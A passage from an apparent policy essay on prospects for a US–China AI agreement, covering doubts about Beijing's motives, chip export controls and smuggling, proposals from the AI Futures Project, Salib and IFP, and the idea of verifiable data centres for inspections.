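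Other critics doubt Beijing's motives. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, they argue that China has a long record of dissembling in arms control and military talks, and would use a dialogue mainly to complain about export controls. The article says they may be right, and notes that foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation at the 2024 talks in Geneva, but it adds that China has paid more attention to frontier AI since then.

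Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to halt AI development. They expect that to change if leaders come to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, and they want an agreement drafted by then. Their argument depends on leaders changing their minds, and nobody can predict when that will happen. It is also a weak argument for inspecting H200 sales, which matter to both governments for ordinary military and commercial reasons.

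The AI Futures Project's plan better addresses the fear of containment because it would let companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, so China wouldn't have to agree to stay behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that Beijing won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, but thinks Washington will also need to threaten to restrict trade. Such a threat might persuade Beijing to negotiate, as the threat of delisting did with audit files. But it could also confirm the suspicion that verification is a tool of containment, and China could respond by restricting rare earth exports.

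The US government hasn't decided what it wants. Rhodium Group says American policy could become a series of bargains with China or a serious effort to enforce the chip controls, but that something in between is more likely. Beijing has little reason to declare its smuggled chips, because Washington might use the list for enforcement a year later.

The US could make some preparations without China's cooperation. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government build a fully verifiable data centre, fund research on verification and improve its own ability to monitor foreign computing. It also recommends closing gaps in the chip controls, which Beijing would dislike. American officials could use the verifiable data centre as a test site to find out what a foreign inspector could learn from a visit before inviting one to a commercial data centre.
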